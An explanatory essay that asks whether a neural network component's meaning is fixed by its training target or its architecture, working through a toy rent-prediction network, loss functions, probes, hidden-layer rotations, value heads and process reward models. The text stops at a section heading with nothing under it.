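# Does the Training Target or the Architecture Fix What a Neural Network's Representations Mean?

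## What does it mean to say that part of a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, that training sets through repeated small corrections. Researchers often describe part of a trained network by what it stands for. They say that a unit in an image classifier represents wheels, that a direction inside a language model represents truth, or that the number a chess program outputs represents the chance of winning. Other people then act on these descriptions. A monitor that flags a language model's lies by reading "truth" from its internal numbers is useful only if those numbers represent truth.

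Nobody writes such meanings into a network by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers do choose the network's architecture and the quantity it has to predict. That quantity may seem to determine what a component means, so that the component means whatever it was trained to predict.

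### A network small enough to write down

Take an invented network that estimates the monthly rent of a flat from two inputs: the floor area $a$, in tens of square metres, and the distance $d$ from the city centre, in kilometres. Between the inputs and the answer sit two hidden units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2a - d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 5 - d), \qquad \text{rent} = 100h_1 + 200h_2 + 100$$

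For a flat of 60 square metres, four kilometres out, $h_1 = 8$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the network estimates a rent of 1,100 euros. The pair (8, 1) is the hidden layer's activation for that flat. The architecture consists of two inputs, one layer of two hidden units, one output, and the connections between them. It doesn't include the weights, so another network with the same architecture but different weights could estimate the heating bill.

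Suppose the records show that the tenant paid 1,200 euros. This figure is the training target, and training compares the network's output with it. The loss is the formula that scores the gap between the two. A common choice is squared error, which for a gap of 100 euros gives $100^2 = 10{,}000$. The training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next flat.

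This network's output learns from recorded rents, so if landlords under-report what they charge, the output will come to estimate the reported rent, whatever we call it. $h_2$ is zero for every flat more than five kilometres from the centre and rises as flats get closer. Someone who looked inside the network might say that $h_2$ represents being central, although no one gave the network a label for that.

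A language model works the same way on a far larger scale. It cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, at every token's position. In the transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, each layer adds its results to a running vector at that position. During the first and longest phase of training, the target is the next token in the text.

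### Reward models, value heads, probes and sparse autoencoders

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Engineers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the last vector into a single number. They train it on pairs of responses, and the target is which of the two a person chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores affects this probability, so adding ten to every score would not change the model's predictions.

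A value head predicts how much more reward a given policy will receive if it continues from the current point. A policy is the model or rule that picks the next words or moves. The training target is the reward the policy later received, or an estimate of it, so the correct prediction for the same half-finished text changes when the policy does. Step scorers, also called process reward models, score partial solutions too, but engineers typically train them on a label for each step, such as correct, neutral or incorrect.

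After a network has been trained, researchers can record its activations and train a small model, called a probe, to predict a label from them. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, uses one logistic regression per layer to predict the true state of the task at that point. The activations are frozen, so training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no human labels at all. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity, and this has sent researchers looking for better units to study. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, and its target is that activation vector itself. An entry, called a feature, usually gets its verbal name after training, once a person or another model has looked at the inputs on which it is active. (Barez and colleagues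 use "feature" more widely, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. That definition builds a good deal of the conclusion into the word.)

### Trained outputs, hidden units and attached readers

The word "represents" covers three quite different situations. One is a trained output, such as the rent estimate. The loss is computed directly from the estimate, and any mismatch with the target produces a correction. Reward scores and value estimates are also trained outputs.

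Nobody compared $h_2$ with anything. Training pressure reaches a hidden unit only by way of the output, and a change to its weights persists if the rent estimates improve. That leaves a lot of freedom. Here is a second network with the same architecture:

$$h_1' = \max(0,\ 2a), \qquad h_2' = \max(0,\ 5 - d), \qquad \text{rent} = 100h_1' + 300h_2' - 400$$

The two networks predict the same rent for any flat of at least 25 square metres within five kilometres of the centre, since both formulas reduce to $200a - 300d + 1100$. If all the flats in a city were like this, the two networks would have the same loss, whichever loss function we used. Yet the first hidden unit depends on floor area alone in one network and on both area and distance in the other.

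A probe or an SAE is an attached reader. Suppose someone trains a probe on the rent network's two hidden activations to predict whether a flat has a metro station nearby. The probe may do this rather well, because stations cluster in city centres. But its training target cannot settle whether the rent network represents metro stations, because that target shaped only the probe.

Loose vocabulary makes the three easy to confuse. Harding, a philosopher, points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers often use "representation" as a synonym for any intermediate activation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this usage is too broad to pick out a useful theoretical kind. Explaining behaviour requires a stronger notion. In one of Harding's invented examples, a language model reads that a doctor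 told a patient "he was unwell" and takes the doctor to be the sick one. When the pronoun is "she", it takes the patient to be sick. The proposed explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. That would explain nothing if it meant only that the model has activations when it reads "doctor".

### Decodable, used, or able to be wrong

The weakest claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations better than chance and better than suitable controls. This claim rests on statistical dependence between the activations and the property. Yetman uses the standard measure, mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Such dependence is common. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields talk about representation, note that on an information-only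 view your heart rate represents your excitement. Mutual information is also symmetric, so smoke carries as much information about fire as fire does about smoke.

Decodability depends on the decoder, too. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes elaborate further processing, and a linear probe would fail. Baker and colleagues therefore treat information in a usable format as a separate level, above bare information. Information counts as usable, however, if some later stage could use it, even if none does.

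A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so that altering it inside the network changes the network's behavior in the way the claim predicts. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can share a great deal of mutual information with a variable without containing any state that functions as a representation of it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found something close to this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which the most recently opened bracket must close first. On harder versions of the task, a probe recovered nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Removing the depth information that the probe had found did not reduce the network's accuracy.

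The next experiment blocked a single link in the network's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. The link ran from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking it reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. The probe could read depth from the network, but the network's answers did not depend on the part of the depth information that the probe had located. Depth may still play a role, since further interventions suggested that the network uses the same directions to determine where to attend.

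Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires two kinds of evidence before saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must eliminate or change the concept's role in the prediction.

The strongest claim is that a component has the function of signaling a property, and so can misrepresent it. Correlation alone doesn't make error possible. Baker and colleagues take the common experience of seeing a face in an electric outlet and suppose, for the sake of argument, that a face-selective brain region responds to faces and outlets in the same way. Its activity is then a perfectly reliable sign of "face or outlet", and the response to the outlet is a mistake only if the region's function is to signal faces. *Is there a future for AI without representation?*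 (2025) makes the same distinction using a thermometer and a rock. Both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, so only the thermometer can show it falsely.

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should include the possibility of error. Harding lists it as one of three criteria, along with information and use. Yetman leaves it out and gives four jointly sufficient conditions: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman argues that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map,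 while someone who systematically misreads an accurate map will reliably get lost.

This seems a good argument against explaining every failure as a misrepresentation. It is a weaker argument against the possibility of misrepresentation, since a map that gets the side streets wrong is clearly capable of error. Safety work often depends on that possibility, because a truth monitor that could never count as mistaken would not be measuring truth.

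Training is the obvious candidate for what gives a component its job, since it repeatedly corrected the rent output towards recorded rents. This explains the appeal of the training target, but philosophers disagree about whether a component gets its job from such a history or from its present use.

### The thesis in two forms

The strong form of the thesis is that the training target alone fixes what a component means. On this view, architecture, starting weights, data and later use may affect how well the component performs, but not what it is about. The modest form covers only trained outputs. If training succeeds, the target fixes which quantity the output estimates, given a particular loss, enough varied data, and inputs like those seen in training. The loss matters because, as Freiesleben explains, it determines the best possible prediction. Under squared error, that is the average of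 the target among cases with the same inputs.

The intuition behind both forms is strongest for the simplest component there is, a single linear layer that turns a hidden vector $h$ into one number:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

If $h$ has 4,096 entries, the layer consists of 4,096 weights and one constant. It could be any of the following.

| What people call $s$ | Training target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
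| Reward score | Which of two responses a person chose | $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ |
| Value estimate | Reward the policy went on to collect | $(s - \text{reward})^2$ |
| Truth probe | A "true" or "false" label on a statement | $-\log \sigma(s)$ if true, $-\log(1 - \sigma(s))$ if false |

The arithmetic is the same in every row. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, writes the value head in this form and lists it beside a reward head with the same output size but a different loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly compares value functions with outcome reward models, which predict at each token whether the final answer will be correct. The two can use the same base model and heads of the same dimensions, and the textbook places the difference in their "semantics and supervision pipeline". If layers with the same form differ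 in meaning, their form can't explain the difference, and the training target looks like the only remaining explanation.

But every row of the table describes a trained output. Even the truth probe, which is an attached reader from the network's side, has its own output and target. So the example supports the modest form but doesn't show what $h$ means. It also leaves out a difference between the rows, since training a reward model or a value head usually changes the underlying network, including $h$, whereas training a probe leaves $h$ unchanged.

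The two rent networks are already a problem for the strong form when it is applied to hidden units. They share a target and an architecture, and they give the same outputs for the flats in question, yet their first units carry different information. A defender could apply the claim to the whole layer instead. In both networks a linear probe could recover area and distance perfectly from the two hidden activations together, so perhaps the target fixes what information the layer contains and leaves open only how the units divide it. Whether real networks behave like that is an empirical question.

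Even the modest form requires a fuller description of the target than the table gives. A value estimate has no definite target until someone names the policy, and a truth probe's target depends on who labelled which statements. Suppose every true statement in the probe's training set was familiar and every false one unfamiliar. A layer that measured familiarity could then reach the same loss as one that measured truth, and its row in the table would be the same.

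## What does a trained output estimate when training succeeds?

A game-playing program that repeatedly reaches the same position might have a two-thirds chance of scoring 0 points from there and a one-third chance of scoring 9. Its value head must output a single number for the position, and any number will be wrong in some games. The best number depends on how the loss penalizes errors.

### Means, medians and probabilities

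Call the input $x$, the output $c$ and the training target $Y$. Under squared loss, the average loss over all cases with the input $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-c)^2 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[Y^2 \mid x] - 2c\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] + c^2$$

The slope of this expression as $c$ changes is $2c - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$, which is negative when $c$ is below $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$, zero when they are equal, and positive when $c$ is above it. So the best output is the conditional mean, the average of the target among cases with the same input. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) gives this derivation and the two that follow. In the game, the conditional mean is 3, a score the program never gets.

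Absolute loss is the size of the miss, $|Y-c|$. Raise $c$ a little, and the miss grows in every case where the target lies below $c$ and shrinks by the same amount wherever it lies above. If $F(c)$ is the share of targets at or below $c$, the slope is

$$F(c) - (1 - F(c)) = 2F(c) - 1$$

The best output is the median of the targets, with half of them on either side. In the game, the best output is 0. Just above 0, two of the three outcomes lie below the output, so raising it further increases the loss.

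| Output | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 4 |
| 9 | 54 | 6 |

The same network, trained on the same games, should output 3 under squared loss and 0 under absolute loss. If the loss penalizes an underestimate more than twice as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, the best output is 9, the top score.

Log loss applies to yes-or-no targets. Let $Y$ be 1 if the program scores any points and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of ones. The average loss is $-p\log c - (1-p)\log(1-c)$, with slope

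$$-\frac{p}{c} + \frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

This is zero when $c = p$, so the best output is the conditional probability, here one third. The mean of a set of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so squared loss on the same labels also gives one third, while absolute loss would give 0.

The loss also affects the number a network computes just before turning it into a probability. Under log loss, the best value for this number is the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If we instead train it directly with squared loss on labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the best value is $2p-1$. When $p$ goes from 90% to 99%, the log odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6, whereas $2p-1$ only rises from 0.80 to 0.98. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) work out this contrast for two bell-shaped classes in *Dynamics to decision*. The two numbers change sign at the same boundary, so the classifiers make identical decisions, but only the log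 odds keep growing steadily with distance from the boundary.

The choice of loss can change which forecast scores best. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process behind the values and always gave the true conditional mean. Another gave 0.05 every day, whatever had happened the day before. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96). The asset was usually worth little and occasionally worth a lot, so its median was less than half its mean, and a low guess was usually closer. Under another common measure, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, the best forecast was 2.4 times the mean. Gneiting concludes that a request for a forecast is meaningful only if it names either the loss or the quantity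 wanted.

Some quantities aren't the best answer under any loss that compares a single forecast with the outcome. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a risk measure that is roughly the average result among the worst few percent of outcomes. So we couldn't get a value head to estimate it just by comparing its one output with the points scored.

### What training has to get right

The derivations give the best number for each input separately, but a network must produce all its outputs from one set of weights. If some setting of the weights gives the conditional mean at every input, that setting also has the lowest average loss over all inputs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states this result for squared loss and for log loss with yes-or-no targets.

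The mean is conditional on whatever the network receives as input. A rent network that receives only the floor area can at best output the average rent of flats that size. If it also receives the distance from the centre, its output estimates the average rent of flats of that size at that distance, although the target hasn't changed. Likewise, a probe receives an activation vector and not the text that produced it, so under squared loss its best output is the average label among all the texts that produce that vector.

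All of this describes the best possible output, which real training may not reach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, separates three requirements: the architecture must be able to express a good predictor, training must find it, and the predictor must also work on new data.

When a network lacks capacity, its output at one input depends on how common the other inputs are. Suppose three positions, coded 0, 1 and 2, have average returns of 0, 9 and 0, and the network can only fit a straight line to them. If the positions are equally common, the best line under squared loss is flat, at a height of 3, which is wrong for all three. If position 1 came up more often, the whole line would rise, including at positions 0 and 2.

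Training can also get stuck. The hidden units in the rent network replace a negative sum with zero, so while a unit's sum is negative, a small change to its weights has no effect on the output. If $h_2$ started out with a negative sum for every flat in the records, training would never correct it, and the network could do no better than one with a single hidden unit. A common remedy, mentioned by Berzal, is to let a small fraction of each negative sum through.

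The amount of data also matters. Training minimizes the average loss over the records, so a flexible network moves towards the average of the recorded targets. With only three recorded games from our position, there is a 30% chance that all three ended with no points, in which case a network that fitted them perfectly would output 0. *Uncertainty Prediction Neural Network (UpNet)* (2024), which applies neural networks to satellite measurements, proves that a network trained with squared loss converges to the conditional mean if the optimizer reaches the optimum and the data set is large enough.

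More data of the same kind doesn't help with inputs that the data never cover. The two rent networks from earlier fit the records equally well if these contain only central flats of at least 25 square metres. For a flat of 60 square metres eight kilometres out, one gives 500 euros and the other gives 800:

$$100 \cdot 4 + 200 \cdot 0 + 100 = 500, \qquad 100 \cdot 12 + 300 \cdot 0 - 400 = 800$$

The training target doesn't favour either network, so which one we get depends on things like the starting weights and the training procedure. We can still call 800 euros the network's estimate of the rent, but the theorem gives us no reason to trust it.

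*cc-Shapley* calls the best function unique only "almost surely", which means that two best functions may differ on inputs that have no chance of occurring. To make the function unique at every point, Panahi and colleagues have to assume that it is continuous and that the data can fall anywhere in the region under study. Training also constrains the function only weakly on rare inputs, because errors there add little to the average loss. An error of 300 euros on one flat in 10,000 adds only 9 to the average squared loss, while an error of 100 euros on every flat adds 10,000.

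Something similar happens in practice. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, describes models that reach similar validation accuracy but differ substantially on data from outside the training distribution. These differences often appear between runs of the same model with different random seeds.

### The target in the records

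In the theorem, $Y$ is whatever the records contain. Suppose a model learns under log loss to predict whether graders will mark answers to maths questions "correct". The graders accept 95% of right answers, 60% of fluent wrong answers, and only 5% of clumsy wrong answers.

The best possible output is 0.60 for a fluent answer that is certainly wrong, and $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.50$ for a clumsy answer with an even chance of being right. A perfectly trained model therefore ranks the fluent wrong answer higher. More data or a larger network would only bring the model's outputs closer to these numbers, which would improve its predictions of the graders but not its judgment of correctness.

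It matters that the graders' mistakes depend on style. If graders accepted the same share of all wrong answers, the output would rise with the chance of being right, and a simple formula could recover that chance. So anyone who says the output represents correctness also needs an argument about how the marks relate to correctness on the inputs in question. The same goes for scores learned from pairwise choices and for value heads.

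### Rotating a hidden layer

The guarantee covers only outputs. In the linear layer $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ has 4,096 entries, we can add to $h$ any vector perpendicular to $w$ without changing $s$ or a loss computed from $s$. There are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to $w$.

We can also change every activation at once and have the next layer undo the change. A rotation is a matrix $Q$ that turns vectors without stretching them, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. If we rotate both the activations and the weights that read them, then

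$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w^\top Q^\top Q h = w \cdot h$$

For the flat of 60 square metres four kilometres out, the rent network has the activation (8, 1) and output weights (100, 200). A rotation turns the activation into (5.6, −5.8) and the weights into (220, 40). The rent is still $5.6 \times 220 - 5.8 \times 40 + 100 = 1{,}100$ euros, but the second entry, which used to measure how central the flat was, now mixes that with the other hidden unit. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) makes the general point that the function depends on the activations and the weights applied to them together.

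In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a rotation to test whether single units have special meanings. They examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an image network trained to classify scenes. For each unit, they marked the parts of many images where it was most active and compared these with regions that people had labelled as lamps, wheels, grass and so on. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area, which is a lenient standard. When they randomly rotated the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer still supports exactly the same classifications, because the next layer can reverse the rotation.

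Like the two rent networks, this result counts against the strong form of the thesis for single units. A unit may detect lamps while its rotated counterpart detects nothing people have a word for. But the experiment also suggests that training doesn't arrive at a basis at random, because the original units were easier to label than the rotated ones. Something besides the outputs favoured that basis. The architecture is an obvious candidate, since it applies its nonlinear step to each unit separately.

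The rent network's hidden units can't output a negative number, so training could not have made them produce our rotated activation, which contains −5.8. The rotation has to come after them as an extra step. Without that step, the simplest changes that preserve the function are more modest. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) mentions two, reordering the units and rescaling them. For example, we can double $h_2$ and halve the weight applied to it.

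Hidden activations can vary much more without changing the output in networks that have no nonlinear steps. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) follows a two-layer linear network on a random walk through weight settings that all give the same output, and the hidden activations change continuously. These solutions differ in what a linear probe can easily read from them and in how sensitive they are to noise. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks, where many weight settings can also implement the same function with different hidden activations and different patterns of similarity between inputs.

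The strong form has better support for whole layers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under some technical assumptions, if two models behave identically, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift can turn one model's final layer into the other's. A suitably adjusted linear probe can then read from one final layer anything that a linear probe can read from the other. This is plausible for a language model, whose tens of thousands of output scores constrain the final vector in many directions. It can't hold in general for a network with a single output, because the final vector can vary in every direction perpendicular to the output weights without changing the output. The result may also fail when models behave only almost identically, since *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* cites work in which models with nearly identical output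 distributions had quite different representations.

### Byrnes's account of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, bases a theory of the brain on the difference between a corrected output and everything upstream of it. In this theory, one part of the brain, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns during life. Another part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies drives and reflexes. An article in the magazine Asterisk illustrates the central puzzle with a scientist who makes an embarrassing mistake in front of an admired colleague. The shame comes largely from the innate part, but "scientist" is a learned concept. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will encode that concept, so it can't wire them to shame.

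In Byrnes's proposal, genes connect each of many small predictors to one innate signal, such as goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone, but don't fix which inputs the predictor will rely on. Each predictor receives many different inputs from the learned part of the brain. When its output fails to match the innate signal that follows, its connections change, so useful inputs gain influence and the others lose it. The output of a goosebumps predictor is useless at birth, but after enough corrections it anticipates goosebumps, and the brainstem can act on it without access to the concepts involved. Everybody ends up with a goosebumps predictor, though the neurons that drive it differ from person to person.

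This modest form of the thesis seems right, but Byrnes's own details suggest that identifying the corrective signal isn't enough to tell us what a predictor's output estimates. In one example, a predictor controls the release of digestive enzymes. If food arrives and there are too few enzymes, the brainstem overrides the predictor upwards. If enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come, it overrides the predictor downwards. Otherwise the predictor's output controls the release and serves as its own target. A predictor wired like this learns to anticipate the next override, whenever that comes. If the circuit instead added the innate signal to the predictor's output, the predictor would learn to estimate the sum of all future signals. Byrnes also points out that the strength of the corrections matters. A predictor that changes much more after a missed event than after a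 false alarm will end up responding to even a very small chance of the event, just as a lopsided loss moved our best output from 0 to 9.

The brain Byrnes describes also has an advantage over many artificial networks because its brainstem both corrects the output and acts on it. This leaves little room for a mismatch between what the output learned to predict and what the rest of the system uses it to represent. In an artificial network, engineers can easily train an output to predict one thing and then use it to represent another.

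Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but cites some encouraging anatomy. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, and a 2023 study of mice found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. These findings make it more plausible that brains contain many separate teaching signals. A direct test of what the predictors' outputs stand for would have to change the teaching signal of a single predictor and check whether its output changes to match.

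## Do value heads and step scorers measure present correctness or later success?

Suppose a language model solving a maths problem writes "7 × 8 = 54", notices the mistake a few lines later and still reaches the right answer. That step could sensibly get a low score because it was wrong, or a high score because the model went on to solve the problem. Researchers have built both kinds of scorer, often under the same name. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" for a model that predicts whether each step is correct, but notes that the literature sometimes uses the term for models that estimate whether a partial solution will eventually lead to a correct answer.

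### A forecast about one policy

A scorer that forecasts the final answer approximates a value function. If $s$ is the text so far and $\pi$ is the policy that will continue it, the value of $s$ is the average reward still to come:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s\,]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In maths training, engineers commonly give a reward of 1 at the end if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and set $\gamma$ to 1. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value is then the probability that the policy succeeds from $s$.

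No training example contains this probability. The target at every position in a response is the final outcome, so if a solution has nine good lines and one fatal one, training pulls all ten estimates towards 0. The estimates can still differ, because similar openings turn up in other responses that succeed. Under squared loss the best output is the average of these ones and zeros, which is the success rate from that point. (This is an advantage of value heads over the "value neurons" that researchers have reported in hidden layers: we know what training compared the output with.)

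The success rate depends on which model continues the text. Say a strong model completes a half-written proof 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. A head trained on the strong model's attempts should output 0.9 for that text, and one trained on the weak model's attempts should output 0.2. Both would be right. If engineers then train the weak model until it succeeds half the time, the second head's output will be too low, although neither the head's weights nor the text has changed.

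In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 partial solutions by a much weaker model with 8 billion weights and asked how likely that model was to succeed. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt also described the weaker model's size and recent success rate and asked GPT-5 to infer its abilities from the partial solution. An 8-billion-weight critic trained on the weaker model's outcomes and given the same expanded prompt had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 was presumably better at maths than the critic, but it had less information about the weaker model.

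One response is to keep retraining the head as the policy changes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, periodically update a success predictor with new attempts by the robot policy it is helping to train. In unfamiliar real-world conditions, this improved success rates by 15–20% over training with a fixed predictor. The updated predictor was also trained on more data, so part of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from the change of policy.

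### Discounting and learning from later predictions

A discount factor below 1 changes what the head estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain success 100 steps away has a value of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, while an even chance of success 10 steps away has a value of $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.45$. A perfectly trained head would rate the even chance higher. Its output depends on both how likely success is and how soon it would come, so we can't read it as a probability of success.

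Engineers also often train a value head on its own later predictions, which they call bootstrapping. The target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step, so training doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Wu, Wang and colleagues prove that training a value head this way needn't change what its output means. At the end of an attempt, the target is the real outcome. One step earlier, the best prediction is the average of those outcomes, and the same averaging applies at each step before that. If a step leads half the time to a state with a success probability of 0.8 and half the time to one with 0.4, the average is 0.6, which is also the probability of success from that step.

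The proof assumes a perfect fit at every stage. If the head wrongly assigns 0.9 to the state whose correct value is 0.4, training pulls the earlier estimate towards 0.85. The robot predictor also departs from the proof because Wu, Wang and colleagues give failed attempts soft targets to make better use of them. Even an ideal predictor trained on those targets might not output the exact success probability.

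### One wrong step, three labels

Step scorers can be trained to predict either present correctness or later success. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes a scorer trained on human labels for each step up to the first mistake. Human labels are expensive, so later projects often use a language model to continue the solution several times from each step, then count how many continuations reach the right answer. Under the soft rule, the step's label is the proportion of continuations that succeed. Under the hard rule, the label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

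| Step | Human label | Soft rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but 6 of 8 continuations succeed | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Right, but 0 of 8 continuations succeed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We might expect the bottom row from a sound first step on a very hard problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) discusses evidence that past correctness and future success could be "orthogonal". It describes DuaShepherd, a scorer that has a separate head for each and performs better than one trained on future success alone.

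The soft label is a noisy estimate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that repeating the sampling from the same step could give a different count. A step with a 50% chance of success would produce six or more successes out of eight about 14% of the time. With enough data this noise should average out, leaving the probability that policy $\pi$ completes the solution correctly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives this probability as the target.

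The hard rule doesn't average out to that probability. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the average hard label is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

which is 0.57 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.90 for $p = 0.25$. A perfectly trained scorer would therefore output 0.90 at a point from which the policy fails three times out of four.

This may explain some of the overconfidence that Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in step scorers in *Know What You Don't Know*. They read the scores as success probabilities and compared them with sampled success rates. Their main scorer came from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had trained it on hard labels after discarding solutions where a judge model disagreed about where the error was. We'd expect such a target to produce high scores. Park and colleagues point to another cause: the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution, and that model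 is not an input to the scorer. On the MATH500 problems, the calibration error, which measures the typical gap between scores and success rates, was 0.28 for a small Llama model and 0.10 for a stronger Qwen model. But on harder competition problems, the small Llama model had the lowest error of the six solvers.

Park and colleagues then replaced the scorer's final layer and trained only that layer on sampled success rates. The small Llama model's calibration error on MATH500 fell from 0.28 to 0.09, so training one layer on a new target was enough to make the scorer's output a much better forecast of success.

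### The Qwen team's comparison

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team tested how much the labels matter. They labelled the steps in 860,000 examples twice, once by the hard rule with eight continuations and once with a larger language model as the judge, and trained one scorer on each set of labels. They trained a third scorer on 264,000 human-labelled examples and a fourth on 440,000 examples from Math-Shepherd, a public data set with sampled-outcome labels.

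In one test, ProcessBench, the scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones. In the other test, a language model writes eight solutions to each problem and the scorer picks one, which is graded only on its final answer.

| Labels | Examples | Locating errors (average F1) | Best of eight (average accuracy, %) |
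|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled outcomes, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampled outcomes, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Only the two scorers trained on the Qwen data used the same queries and responses, so the gap between their scores, 40.1 and 46.5, is the clearest evidence that the labels themselves matter. The human-labelled set contains different problems and solutions. It is also the smallest set, and its problems come from a single benchmark, yet its scorer did best on the harder competition problems. The amount of data can't explain that result, but the choice of solutions might. The two sampled-outcome sets differ in size and in which models wrote and continued the solutions, so the extra data may not account for the whole improvement from 28.9 to 40.1.

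Results by difficulty are more revealing than the averages. On flawless solutions to Olympiad problems, the scorer trained on the Qwen team's sampled outcomes found no error in 41% of cases, compared with 97% for the judge-trained scorer. The sampled-outcome scorer's results look like forecasts of success, since correct steps on hard problems are often followed by a wrong final answer. On easy school problems, it did better than the judge-trained scorer (74.0 versus 60.9 F1). The Math-Shepherd scorer had the opposite fault. It passed 94% of the flawless Olympiad solutions but located only 7% of the errors in flawed ones. Describing a target as "sampled outcomes" is therefore incomplete without saying which model did the sampling and on which problems.

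The ranking of the sampled-outcome, judge and human labels in the table's last three rows reversed when the scorers chose among eight answers. A plausible reason is that this test counts any right answer, however the model reached it, which should favour a scorer that forecasts answers. The reversal is weak evidence, though, because the three results span only one percentage point and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%.

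The difference between the two meanings is clearer in solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on 259 such solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, a competition benchmark. The scorer trained on human labels located the error in 28% of them, and the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd in 1%. They also found that the best way to combine step scores depended on how the scorer was trained. The last score worked best for scorers trained on sampled outcomes, as expected if every score forecasts the same final answer, because the last one draws on the whole solution. The product or minimum of the scores worked better for scorers trained on human or judge labels, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct.

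### Step scores without step labels

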